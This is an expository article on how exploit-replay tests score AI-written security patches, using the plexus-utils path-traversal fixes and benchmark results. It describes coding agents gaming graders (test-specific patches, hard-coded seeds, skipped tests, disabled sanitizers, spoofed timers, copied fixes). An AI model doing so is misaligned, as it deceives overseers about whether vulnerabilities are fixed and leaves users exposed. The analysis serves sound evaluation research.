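# Exploit-blocking tests as a measure of security in training and scoring code models

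## How a security patch is tested by replaying the exploit

Automated vulnerability repair uses software to correct security flaws in other software. Early tools each handled a few kinds of flaw that follow a fixed pattern. Language models now attempt a much wider range. The model receives a program's source code and some evidence of the flaw, and it returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Experts cannot read every patch, so patches are usually judged by an automated test, which runs the known attack against the patched program to see whether it still works.

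This test, called exploit replay, checks individual patches. Developers of AI models also use such tests to score their models, choose training examples and compute rewards during training, so it matters a good deal what a pass establishes.

### The materials of the test

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use to break a security property of a program, such as by reading secret data or writing files where none should go. An ordinary bug makes some test fail, but Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberForge* that a vulnerability stays dormant under the existing tests and in normal use, and only hostile input triggers it. Their system creates training material by planting new vulnerabilities in real C and C++ projects, and it keeps each one only if all the project's tests still pass with it in place.

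The hostile input or script that demonstrates the vulnerability is called a proof of concept (PoC), though some authors call it a proof of vulnerability (PoV). It can be a few dozen bytes presented as an image file. Many PoCs come from fuzzers, which are programs that feed mutated inputs to other programs until one causes a failure.

C and C++ programs often break silently, for example by reading past the end of a buffer, getting some garbage and carrying on. A sanitizer is a tool compiled into the program that stops it when such an error occurs and prints a report, which gives the type of error (a heap buffer overflow, say) and the stack of function calls then in progress. The place where the sanitizer reports the failure is the crash site. The root cause, the defect whose correction removes the vulnerability for every input, may lie elsewhere. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey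 of the field, therefore define the location of a vulnerability separately from the location of its fix, since the two may differ. An earlier study cited by Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, found that the fix changed a function on the crash stack in roughly 60% of cases, while in the rest the report did not list the function that needed repair.

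The next step is to run the project's existing test suite, which its developers wrote to check that features work. These suites vary widely in size. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists about 129,000 tests for the compiler project LLVM, which has some nine million lines of code, and about a hundred for the network analyser Wireshark, which has six million.

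The reference patch is the fix that researchers treat as correct when they judge other patches. It is usually the developers' own fix. *PatchBench* (2026) uses a more laborious method. It moves old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same project, alters the code so that a memorised historical patch no longer works, and uses a new reference patch written by hand. Replaying an exploit does not require a reference patch.

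### From a test result to a score, a filter or a reward

A benchmark collects vulnerable programs, each with its PoC, and a model tries to repair them all. The score is the percentage of its patches that pass. On SEC-bench, a set of 150 vulnerabilities from 24 C and C++ projects, Lbath and colleagues report a score of 74.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

Rejection sampling uses the same kind of test result as a filter. A capable "teacher" model attempts many tasks, the researchers discard every attempt that fails the test, and a "student" model learns to imitate the rest. Lbath and colleagues discarded all failed attempts, including those that ended in a false claim of success. Training on the rest raised a 31-billion-parameter student's score on SEC-bench from 58.0% to 72.7%.

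In reinforcement learning, the test result is converted to a number, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and training makes the behaviour that earned high numbers more likely. This happens for every attempt throughout training, which is why *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report of a language model trained partly on security tasks, says the check must be accurate and deterministic and take little compute. The task there was to reproduce vulnerabilities, not repair them, and the reward was based on the error type and crash location in the known sanitizer report.

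Many methods for training models to repair code do not yet run any code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes systems that reward textual similarity to the reference patch, and notes that reliable execution signals are often missing for vulnerabilities. It recommends using execution as the main reward wherever patches are testable. Another survey, *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025), warns that poorly shaped rewards can make a model overfit to weak tests.

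### The acceptance rule and what it samples

The usual rule accepts a patch when three conditions hold:

1. The patched program builds.
2. The PoC, run against the patched program, no longer produces its effect.
3. The existing tests still pass.

Yu and colleagues state the rule that a patch to a codebase *C* is correct if the patched code passes every test in a suite *T* and withstands an input *poc*. These conditions are easy to check, but meeting them doesn't reliably show that the patch is correct.

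Condition 2 needs care even when considered alone, because a PoC that never ran also produces no effect. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repair system that attacks its own patches, therefore allows three outcomes: reproduced, blocked and inconclusive. A timeout, a failed build or a missing test harness counts as inconclusive and earns the patch no credit.

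A little notation shows how much the rule leaves open. Let *V* be the set of all inputs that trigger the flaw, and *B* the set of legitimate inputs. Write *P′* for the patched program. A correct patch satisfies two requirements:

- for every *v* in *V*, *P′*(*v*) does not show the harmful effect;
- for every *b* in *B*, *P′*(*b*) is what the program is supposed to do.

This picture goes back to *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (Gu, Barr and colleagues, 2010), which studied bug fixes in general. The paper defines a fix's coverage as the extent to which it handles the triggering inputs, and its disruption as the new deviations from intended behaviour that it introduces. An ideal fix handles every triggering input without introducing any deviations. Replay checks only one member of *V*, the PoC, and the test suite checks only a finite sample of *B*.

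A large test suite can provide a lot of evidence about *B*, but a suite of any size provides almost none about *V*, because the vulnerable program passed the same tests before it was patched. If one of them had visibly triggered the flaw, the developers would have known. For both LLVM, with 129,000 tests, and Wireshark, with a hundred, the evidence that the patch closes *V* is therefore a single input, the PoC. Rerunning it can't show that the patch blocks the other inputs in *V*. That requires an argument about the code, namely that the patch removes whatever the PoC has in common with them.

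*V* and *B* can also overlap. A reasonable request may crash a program, and the patched program must then return the right answer as well as avoid the crash, but Condition 2 does not test whether the answer is right.

### An archive extractor, fixed twice

An example from Iranmanesh and colleagues makes this concrete. The Java library plexus-utils, in use throughout the Maven build system, has a class called `Expand` that unpacks archives. For each entry in an archive, its method `extractFile` originally did two things that matter here. It computed a path on disk:

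`File f = FileUtils.resolveFile(dir, entryName);`

Then it opened a file at that path for writing, with `new FileOutputStream(f)`. Here `dir` is the directory the user wants to unpack into, and `entryName` is whatever name the archive's creator chose. Nothing between the two steps checked where the path led.

If `dir` is `/tmp/x/target`, an entry named `../escape.txt` resolves to `/tmp/x/escape.txt`, because two dots mean "one directory up". The file lands outside the directory the user chose, so an attacker can plant files elsewhere on the machine of anyone who unpacks the archive. No memory error occurs and no sanitizer would report anything, so the test has to check for a file outside the chosen directory.

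Weimer (2013), in *plexus-utils*, a bug report filed with Red Hat, described the missing protection and suggested removing the class altogether, as it seemed to have no users left, "not even a test case". The record notes a fix in May 2016, in version 3.0.24. The maintainers had put a check between the two steps, which throws an error under this condition:

`!f.getAbsolutePath().startsWith(dir.getAbsolutePath())`

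The patched program rejects an entry unless its full path begins with the full path of the extraction directory. For `../escape.txt`, the check compares `/tmp/x/escape.txt` with `/tmp/x/target`. The first does not begin with the second, so the program rejects the entry and the PoC no longer works.

An entry named `../target_EVIL/f` resolves to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which is in a sibling directory outside the extraction directory. But `startsWith` compares characters, not directories, and this path starts with `/tmp/x/target`, so the check raises no error and the program writes the file.

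The second fix came in November 2025. As the copy in openSUSE's *File plexus-utils-CVE-2025-67030.patch of Package plexus-utils* (2025) shows, it first converts both paths to canonical form, which resolves dots and symbolic links, and then makes this comparison:

`canonicalFilePath.startsWith(canonicalDirPath + File.separator)`

The program now requires each entry's path to begin with `/tmp/x/target/`, including the final slash, and refuses any other entry unless its path is the extraction directory itself. The sibling's path has an underscore in place of that slash, so the program refuses it. Files that belong inside the directory still pass.

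| Archive entry | Path on disk | Original code | 2016 check | 2025 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | writes | refuses | refuses |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | writes | writes | refuses |
| `subdir/normal.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/subdir/normal.txt` | writes | writes | writes |

In the first row, the incomplete and complete fixes give the same result, so replaying `../escape.txt` can't distinguish them. Adding more attacks like it wouldn't help, because the 2016 check also stops deeper chains, such as `../../`, that land above the target directory. The two fixes give different results only for an entry that exploits the shared prefix.

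Condition 3 cannot have contributed much, because Weimer found no test for the class in 2013, and the class's test file, `ExpandTest.java`, first appears in the 2025 change. That file includes a test with a sibling directory and another that unpacks a harmless archive.

Iranmanesh and colleagues stress that the 2016 fix targeted the right weakness in the right place in the code and got only the boundary wrong. That fix predates language models that write patches, whereas the 2025 change lists GitHub's AI assistant Copilot as its author, with a human co-author. By then, the gap had been open for nine and a half years. The gap has its own identifier in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-67030*.

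Reference patches can also be incomplete. A benchmark that used the 2016 fix as its standard would count the open sibling path as correct behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that even developers who know a codebase well often fix the symptom rather than the cause.

### Why the rule prevails

Gu and colleagues observed in 2010 that programmers who test a fix usually rerun the input that caused the problem and move on if no error occurs. They attributed about 9% of all entries in the Apache foundation's bug database to bad fixes, counting duplicates.

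Researchers in automated repair came to prefer the rule to two alternatives. In the first, experts compare each patch with the developers' fix. This is probably the most accurate method, but it takes so much work that researchers who use it on vulnerabilities of all kinds typically check only a sample. The second measures how closely the text of the patch resembles the reference patch. This takes almost no effort, but it is misleading because a patch with one wrong variable name can look nearly perfect and fix nothing. Both methods need a reference patch, which a newly found vulnerability does not have.

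Exploit replay needs only the PoC and the tests. It runs unattended and resembles the automatic checks that mature projects already apply to every change. It is also more repeatable than a language model's judgment. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that model judges returned different verdicts on the same PoC from one run to the next. Test results can also vary between runs, so Lbath and colleagues admitted a project to their collection only if its tests gave identical results five times in a row.

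Yu and colleagues surveyed how earlier repair tools had validated their patches. Of the 24 tools in their table, 13 run tests. Five of these (ExtractFix, CodeRover-S, SAVER, VFix and CrashFixer) replay only the PoC, which drops condition 3. The other eight (CrashRepair, CPR, Fix2Fit, PatchAgent, San2Patch, WilliamT, VulnFix and Zero-Shot) also run the existing functional tests. Of the 11 tools that don't run tests, eight rely on manual comparison and three on textual similarity.

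Yu and colleagues object that the rule assumes a test suite covering everything the program is meant to do, which even mature projects are unlikely to have. They found that over 40% of the patches the rule accepted failed tests the developers had written for their own fix. The objection is sound for *B*, but the problem is worse for *V*, because a fuller suite of ordinary tests would not help there.

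### One PoC to guide the repair and to judge it

In most systems, the PoC is the main clue for writing the patch as well as the test of whether it works. Hu and colleagues write that vulnerability repair often starts from a single exploit and uses it both to trigger the flaw and to validate the result. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark for finding and patching vulnerabilities, the repair prompt gives the model the PoC and the sanitizer's crash log, directs it to the source file that the log mentions, and explains which test stages show that the patch works. Wang and colleagues describe the common pattern as a loop in which the agent locates the fault, writes a patch, runs the PoC and the tests, and feeds any failure into the next attempt until everything passes.

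Iranmanesh and colleagues call this the oracle-reuse problem, where an oracle is whatever decides whether a program behaved correctly. If the model had never seen the PoC, blocking it would be some evidence that the patch handles attacks the model had not seen. Blocking it gives no such evidence when the model has the PoC and can run it after every edit. The loop ends when the PoC fails, so every patch it produces will block the PoC, whether or not the patch closes the rest of *V*. Given `../escape.txt` and the plexus-utils source, such a loop could stop at the 2016 check, with all three conditions met.

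## Correct, overfitted and gamed fixes

The 2016 check in plexus-utils is far from the worst patch that exploit replay would accept. Someone could also have put this line between the two steps of `extractFile`:

`if (entryName.equals("../escape.txt")) throw new IOException();`

The PoC also fails against this line, but an attacker can get past it by renaming one file. Researchers have terms for the differences between such patches but don't all use them the same way.

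### Four terms and two questions

A patch is *plausible* if it passes the tests used to judge it. It is *correct* if no input in *V* still does harm and every input in *B* produces the right result. A plausible patch is *overfitted* if untested inputs can still exploit the vulnerability or if the patch breaks legitimate behavior. These three terms describe how the patched program behaves.

A fix is *gamed* if it passes by detecting the test, interfering with the grader or copying an existing answer. Reward hacking is the general term for earning a score or reward in these ways. A fix can be both gamed and overfitted, like the line above. It can also be both gamed and correct, if a model copies the developers' fix and that fix is complete.

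Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the new condition refers to the violated rule or to the particular attack, and whether the patch changed the product code or the grader. In plexus-utils, the rule is that extracted files stay inside the chosen directory. Both of the maintainers' fixes express that rule, though the 2016 version gets it slightly wrong, whereas the line above mentions only a file name. A rough test for the first question is whether somebody who knew the rule but had never seen the PoC could have written the condition.

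| Patch to plexus-utils | What the new condition refers to | What the patch changed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 check | the rule | product code | correct |
| 2016 check | the rule, stated wrongly | product code | overfitted |
| Refuse `../escape.txt` | the attack | product code | overfitted and gamed |
| Skip the test with the sibling directory | nothing (no new condition) | grader | gamed |

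Neither question can distinguish a copied fix from the original, because the two have the same text. Only a record of how the model worked can reveal the copying, and even that can't if the model recalled the fix from its training data.

### How program repair came to speak of overfitting

GenProg, an early and influential repair tool for C programs, makes patches by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the same program, and it searches until the program passes all its tests. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches and the patches from two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch plausible only if it produced the right output for every test input, which is slightly stricter than passing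 the tests. For 37 of GenProg's 55 defects, none of the reported patches were plausible, because some tests checked only that the program exited with code 0, the usual signal for success, and ignored its output. GenProg had a correct patch for two defects.

Most of the plausible patches only removed functionality. Of GenProg's 110, 104 had the same effect as deleting a single line or block, or inserting a single early return or exit. Some patches deleted critical checks, and some introduced new integer and buffer overflows. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects, compared with 27 for AE and 18 for GenProg. Its patches were correct for three defects. Passing a test is poor evidence of repair if a tool that can only delete code does this well on it.

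When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with corrected scripts and with extra tests that exposed each wrong patch, it found no patches, wrong or correct. They suggest that its search space contained too few correct patches, or that its search was too close to random to find them.

They also examined ClearView, which did much better on security flaws than the other tools. It observes normal runs of a program, learns properties that hold throughout, and enforces them when an attack breaks them. In their analysis, it successfully patched nine of ten vulnerabilities, and at least four of those patches were correct. Because the properties come from normal behaviour, they approximate the rule the program is meant to follow, even though nobody wrote that rule down.

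The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning, where it describes a model that has adapted too closely to its training data and does badly on data held back for evaluation. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, applied the idea to program repair in 2015. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six C programs from a first-year programming course. The instructor's versions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each program had two independent test suites, one that the instructor had written from the specification and one that the researchers had derived from a reference solution to exercise every branch. The repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (also called RSRepair), built their patches using one suite, and the researchers ran the other on the result. A patch was overfitted if it passed every test in the suite used to build it but failed some in the other.

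Patches built with higher-coverage suites overfitted less. When a program already passed most of its tests, RSRepair often left it worse than before.

The students also overfitted, and the tools did no better than the students. The course software showed the students only how many of the instructor's tests ran and how many passed, so they could hardly have written code to suit a particular test. Overfitting in its original sense therefore implies no intent. It tends to happen when somebody works towards a small sample of the required behaviour. Exploit replay is an extreme case because its sample of *V* is a single input.

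### Repairs that miss the rule

An honest attempt at a fix can fail because it is incomplete. *MemRepair* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in the multimedia framework GPAC. When GPAC reads an MP3 tag, it adds 10 to the tag's size and allocates a buffer of that length. If the size is close to the largest number the variable can hold, the sum wraps around to a very small number, and GPAC copies the whole tag into a tiny buffer. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, fixed the addition, which was a real bug, but did not add the check that the copy also needed.

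Other patches add a guard at the crash site, based on the sanitizer report. In one *PatchBench* task, on the chemistry library RDKit, OpenAI's coding agent Codex enlarged an array just before the line where it overflowed. That array no longer overflows, but other inputs carry the same malformed values into different arrays, which still do. The new code refers to the state of the program at the moment of failure, rather than to the rule or the PoC. *PatchBench* identifies such guards as the most common failure among patches that stopped the PoC.

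Some patches close *V* but damage *B*. To fix an overflow in nDPI, a library that classifies network traffic, the repair system Buttercup deleted the whole block of code that extracts metadata from encrypted connections, so nDPI could no longer extract it. Kali, a repair system that only removes functionality, would have found the same patch. Deletion is sometimes correct, though. When a program frees the same memory twice, removing the second call may be the right fix. Other patches add a check so broad that it rejects valid input. In assimp, which imports 3D models, Anthropic's Claude Code stopped an overflow by rewriting a loop with a new counter, but the program then returned a different number of faces for the same model.

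All of these fixes are overfitted, but none shows signs of gaming. In *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for coding agents, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail reward gives the same score to a structural repair and a workaround for the symptom.

### Patches written for the test

Capable code models can write patches that recognise a test, much as the line that refuses `../escape.txt` recognises the PoC. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests of real Python projects without solving the reported problem. One patch, for the astronomy library astropy, inspects the call stack and behaves differently only when it finds two particular test functions there. Another, for the web framework Django, is supposed to pass on certificate settings for encrypted database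 connections, but does so only when the files have the exact names used in the test.

Those patches came from a model with instructions to cheat. Rajan found similar code in a public set of agent runs that had served as training data for another model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The creators of that set had kept each run because its patch passed the tests. One patch skips a comparison when it meets the exact path that the test checks:

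`if "root[4]['b'][2]" in path: continue`

Tests of random behaviour usually fix a seed, the starting number that makes a random generator repeat the same sequence. Another patch exploits this by examining the generator to recognise the test's seeds, then returning answers from a hard-coded table that works only for those seeds.

The same data contains wrong patches that look less suspicious. One removes two checks from the part of a login system that issues access tokens, including the check that the connection uses HTTPS. Rajan's second set of training runs includes a patch that sends a cookie to every subdomain of a site, although the relevant option exists to prevent that. Both patches weaken security and passed their tests. They are overfitted, but neither refers to a test, so the code alone is not enough to call them gamed.

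### Changing the grader, or borrowing the answer

A model can also leave the flaw in place and change whatever would reveal it. A model that can edit the sibling-directory test in plexus-utils can mark the test as skipped, or weaken its assertion so that the escaped file counts as a success. With a C program, it could remove the compiler option that adds the sanitizer. The PoC would then often do its damage without producing a crash report, and a grader that relies on crash reports would record a pass. Unlike the file-name filter, such a patch doesn't block the PoC.

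A model can copy a known fix without tampering with the grader. *PatchBench* gives an example from OpenEXR, an image library. Codex added the same guard as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. The main differences were a comment, the wording of an error message and a changed loop bound. Copying does not require web access, because a model may have seen the historical fix in training. A copied fix can make the program safe, but it is poor evidence that the model could repair a vulnerability nobody has fixed yet. It also repeats any mistake in the original, so a model that remembered the 2016 check would reproduce its gap.

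The Qwen Team classified seven such behaviours using logs of agents working on ordinary bug reports. The table below condenses their definitions, and its last column applies each one to vulnerability repair.

| Behaviour | Definition | Equivalent in vulnerability repair |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Code specialised to visible tests, sample inputs, file names or expected strings | Refuse the PoC's file name |
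| Test-oracle tampering | Changes to assertions, expected outputs or the tests themselves, including skips | Accept the escaped file as a success |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes to the configuration or environment that runs the tests | Build without the sanitizer |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Choices based on how the grader probably works | Leave a known gap because only the PoC will run |
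| Solution artifact retrieval | Fetching or applying the actual fix | Download the developers' commit |
| External fix lookup | Searching outside sources for information about the fix | Search for the CVE number |
| Repository-history mining | Using the project's version history to reconstruct a later fix | Search the log for the security commit |

"Visible-test overfitting" is much narrower here than overfitting in Smith and colleagues' sense. Neither the students' programs nor the 2016 check would qualify. The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, which is an undeserved pass. An ordinary false positive arises passively from gaps in the tests, while a hack requires the agent to actively exploit something. The final patch may look the same either way, so the team examines the whole run to tell them apart.

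That makes the classification more informative but less certain. The Qwen Team calls these behaviours "hacking-susceptible", and some of their examples are mild. Under test-oracle tampering, they list an agent that added its own test file to the test directory to reproduce a bug, although it knew it should leave the tests alone. Under harness tampering, they list an agent that planned to skip some browser tests on versions of a library where the feature does not work, which maintainers routinely do for good reasons. They acknowledge that such skips need to be distinguished from legitimate ones.

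In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents programming-contest problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the testing script, both of which the agents could edit. They sorted the agents' behaviour into three groups. The first two, hardcoding test cases and modifying the testing procedure, count as reward hacking. The third, heuristic solutions, covers programs that use a structured shortcut that works for many inputs, such as solving small cases by brute force and returning 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues call these misaligned but not clear reward hacking, because a heuristic can also be an agent's best effort. The closest equivalent in security is a patch that adds a guard at the crash site.

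Their borderline cases involve Google's Gemini, which sometimes deleted the test files after its solution had passed. They put this down to training that rewards tidying up, and did not count it as hacking. They did count one run in which Gemini edited the testing script before a final test, although its solution was correct even under the original script.

### Hard cases

To answer the question about the rule, one must know which rule the program broke. In mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, there are two candidates. mruby compiles a program to bytecode, which a virtual machine then executes. If a function call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler places them side by side. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array, and the virtual machine uses the count to determine that it should read them from an array. *PatchBench* traces the vulnerability CVE-2022-1276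 to an inconsistency in the compiler. In certain assignments, two extra values take up argument slots, so packing should begin at 13 ordinary arguments, but a later check still uses 14. A call can therefore reach the virtual machine with 15 arguments and no array. The machine then treats the first argument as the address of an array and reads memory it should not.

The developers corrected the number in the compiler. An agent instead added a check in the virtual machine that the value is an array, which stopped the PoC from working. The check enforces a valid rule, that the machine must not read something else as an array, and one could write it without having seen the PoC. But that is only the last rule the bug breaks. Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments the same way without the new check, and a similar assignment to an array slice still reads out of bounds. Worse, when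 the first argument is itself an array, the check succeeds, the machine unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list, and the program computes an answer from the wrong values without any error. The patch is overfitted with respect to both *V* and *B*, but it isn't gamed.

Liu and colleagues report a patch with the same structure but reach the opposite verdict. In njs, a JavaScript engine for the nginx web server, the code that handles promises (objects standing for results not yet available) can produce an invalid object that later crashes the bytecode interpreter. The developers stopped the invalid object at its source, whereas the repair system MemRepair added a check in the interpreter just before the point of the crash. Liu and colleagues call the two patches behaviourally equivalent, but they also say such interceptions block the trigger "for the tested scenario", which is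 a much weaker claim.

However far it is from the developers' fix, the guard is correct if every route by which the invalid object can do harm passes through the guarded instruction. It may then also catch invalid objects from other sources. If another instruction can use the object first, the guard is inadequate, as in the mruby case. The PoC and the regression tests cannot distinguish these possibilities, so they show only that the njs patch is plausible, not that it is correct. This situation is fairly common. Of the 116 SEC-bench vulnerabilities that MemRepair resolved, 30 had patches that left out at least one file the developers had changed.

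A third patch shows that the classification can depend on how the vulnerability is defined. CVE-2019-13309 concerns memory leaks in the image-processing suite ImageMagick. The developers fixed leaks in two files. MemRepair fixed the leak on the PoC's path but missed those in the other file, which the tests never reached. If *V* contains every input that triggers any of the leaks under that identifier, the patch is overfitted. It could be called a correct repair of one leak if each is treated as a separate flaw. The wider definition is more useful because users who install a fix for a numbered vulnerability expect it to remove the whole vulnerability. Liu and colleagues group this patch, too, under behaviourally equivalent repairs, but they concede that it shows a limitation of test-driven repair.

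A model can also alter the grader's behavior while editing only product code. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a weakness in KernelBench, a benchmark that asks models for fast programs for graphics processors. The grader measures speed with a standard Python timer, and the submitted code runs where it can replace that timer. A submission that makes the timer always return zero gets an infinite measured speedup, however slow it is. Something similar is possible in C programs. AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, takes default settings from a function that the program itself may define, so a few lines in an ordinary source file can switch off its leak detection. Judging whether a fix is gamed therefore requires checking what the change affects when the test runs, as well as which file it edits.

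### Two identical patches

Suppose two models receive the plexus-utils task with `../escape.txt` as the PoC, and both submit identical copies of the 2016 check. One model wrote it on the mistaken assumption that `startsWith` compares whole directory names. The other recognized that `startsWith` compares characters, so a sibling directory would get through, and left the gap because the test did not cover it.

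The difference doesn't matter to anyone who runs the library, since the same archive defeats both patches. Nor does it matter to a benchmark score that is meant to count working repairs. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow this principle in *TestJack* when they audit patches that benchmarks have accepted. In one task, a compressed snapshot had to be shorter than another. A model cut the end off the compressed data, which made the comparison come out right but left the file unreadable. In another task, which involved assigning values to part of a list, a model overlooked what happens when a list is assigned to itself in reverse order. The first looks like cheating and the second like an oversight, but Yao and colleagues reject both because a test of something the task required fails on the patch and passes on the reference solution.

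A model told to avoid solving the problem can still write a correct fix. Rajan told a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write passing patches that did not solve the problem, without showing it any of the reference patch. Of the 91 patches that passed, 28 matched the reference patch, and the model labelled one of these a "minimal true fix". If a flaw is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the correct one.

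Intent matters because it helps predict a model's later patches. If both models are told that `startsWith` compares characters and try again with the same PoC and tests, the mistaken model will add the missing separator, while the other, which already knew this, will submit the same patch. On the next project, the first model will make mistakes where its knowledge falls short, while the second will tend to leave open any gap the tests don't cover, including gaps it has noticed. Reinforcement learning would reward both patches equally but strengthen different habits, because it makes the reasoning that led to a patch more likely along with the patch itself.

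Some evidence suggests that such habits carry over between kinds of task. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied a 27-billion-parameter model on programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests, which a model can pass only by cheating. They compared passages where the model moved towards a hack with passages where it declined one, and derived a direction in its internal activity that separates the two. Damping activity along that direction reduced hacking both in programming and in tasks set in ordinary language. One would expect this result if the model's hacks in different fields share some internal cause. It is weaker evidence about any particular patch, because an intervention can work in two settings without showing why the model acted as it did in either.

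Intent is also hard to establish. Meek and colleagues used another model to label the passages, and its labels agreed with human ones only moderately well (an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.784). Part of the work needed a second round of labelling because some passages marked as hacking contained only a hack that was considered and then rejected. Circumstances matter too, as Gabor and colleagues saw far more hacking on problems whose tests rejected valid answers, where an honest solution could fail.

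By the two questions at the start, both identical patches are overfitted and neither is gamed, because the condition expresses the rule and the change is in product code. The Qwen Team's scheme would classify the second model's run as evaluator-aware patching, provided that its reasoning was on record. Without that record, the only way to distinguish the models is to give them more tasks in which the test and the rule differ, and see which one they follow.

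## What a benchmark score based on exploit replay measures

OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stops the PoC in 97.3% of the tasks in a 300-task version of SEC-bench. This score counts plausible patches, which stop the PoC but may not be correct, so it does not show that AI can fix almost any known memory error in C and C++. Calculating the repair rate also requires the wrong share, which is the fraction of accepted patches that are not correct. An agent with a replay score *s* and a wrong share *w* has correctly repaired *s*(1 − *w*) of the tasks.

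A benchmark based on exploit replay measures *s* but not *w*. Estimating *w* requires a stricter check, such as extra tests or review by a human expert. One estimate is Yu and colleagues' figure of over 40%, which comes from developers' own tests. Four other groups published relevant results in 2026, using tasks chosen in very different ways.

### Flaws that lie away from the crash

*PatchBench*, from the University of Maryland, first looked at where Codex had made its changes on SEC-bench. In 81% of cases, Codex had changed a function on the crash stack, which is often the right place. But in 92 of the 300 tasks, the developers had fixed the bug elsewhere, and 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks still changed a function on the stack and stopped the PoC.

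The team then built a benchmark entirely from tasks of this kind. They started from ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ projects, and kept only those where the developers' fix lies off the crash stack. They also compared two sets of functions. *F*c contains the functions on the crash stack. *F*p contains the functions on the stack when the program, running the PoC, first reaches code that the developers changed. A task qualified only if the two sets had little in common:

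|*F*p ∩ *F*c| / |*F*p ∪ *F*c| ≤ 1/2

In most tasks that meet this condition, something that went wrong earlier causes the crash. The final set has 213 tasks from 32 projects.

Eleven agents attempted every task, most with a budget of $5 each. They had the PoC, the sanitizer report and a command for rerunning the PoC, but no web access. The prompt told them to fix the root cause and keep the program working. The researchers tested each patch against other inputs that trigger the same vulnerability, and compared the program's behaviour on harmless inputs with that of the reference patch. On average, 83.1% of the patches stopped the PoC, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks. The replay score was thus 1.83 times the solve rate, and about 45% of the patches that stopped the PoC were wrong.

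| Agent and model | Stops the PoC (%) | Stops all exploit variants tried (%) | Solved (%) | Wrong share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 | 39 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 58.2 | 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 | 42 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 56 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 44.1 | 43 |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5 | 39.9 | 29.6 | 36 |
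| Average of all eleven agents | 83.1 | 65.9 | 45.3 | 45 |

The top four agents by replay score are within two points of each other, but they solved between 42% and 59% of tasks. Two of them use OpenHands and differ only in the model. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol raises the replay score by 1.9 points and the solved rate by 15.9 points, so someone who saw only the replay scores would think the newer model was hardly any better at repair. Ranking by replay score also puts agents in the wrong order. OpenHands with GPT-5 is fourth of the eleven agents by replay score but eighth by tasks solved, behind OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stopped far fewer PoCs.

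RoboDuck, a repair system that the security company Theori built for a competition, has the lowest replay score and also the lowest wrong share. Part of the reason may be that it lets the model end a run without a patch when the model's confidence is low. A user would rather have no patch than a wrong one, but a replay score counts a run that ends without a patch as a failure and a wrong patch that stops the PoC as a success.

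The average in the table drops by 17 points when the score counts exploit variants and by another 21 when it also counts behaviour, so more of the loss comes from *B* than from *V*. A budget five times as large raised Codex's solved rate only to 61.5%. Every agent failed on 67 of the tasks. The solved rate also slightly overstates success, because the researchers read Codex's successful patches and found that 7.1% left the root cause partly unfixed.

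The selection of tasks makes the gap larger. *PatchBench* leaves out every task whose defect is on the crash stack, which excludes 208 of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench. In those tasks, a guard close to the crash may well be the right fix, so a patch that stops the PoC is more likely to be correct. Suppose that 45% of accepted patches were wrong on the other 92 tasks and none were wrong on the 208. About 14% would then be wrong across all of SEC-bench. That figure is surely too low, since patches for defects on the stack can be incomplete too, but it shows why dividing another benchmark's score by 1.83 would be a mistake.

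### What the failed patches did

The researchers sorted the failures into four patterns. The most common is a guard at the crash site, like the enlarged array in RDKit. It accounts for just over half of each agent's patches that stopped the PoC but failed the stricter tests: 41 of 81 for Codex, 47 of 87 for Claude Code, and 39 of 72 for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

In another pattern, the agent also edits the wrong part of the code, but its patch blocks the exploit variants and the error shows only in the program's output. The assimp overflow came from a loop that skipped an invalid face of a 3D model without advancing its counter. Claude Code replaced the counter instead of correcting the skip, which changed the number of faces. A third group of patches deletes the faulty code, as Buttercup's patch for nDPI did.

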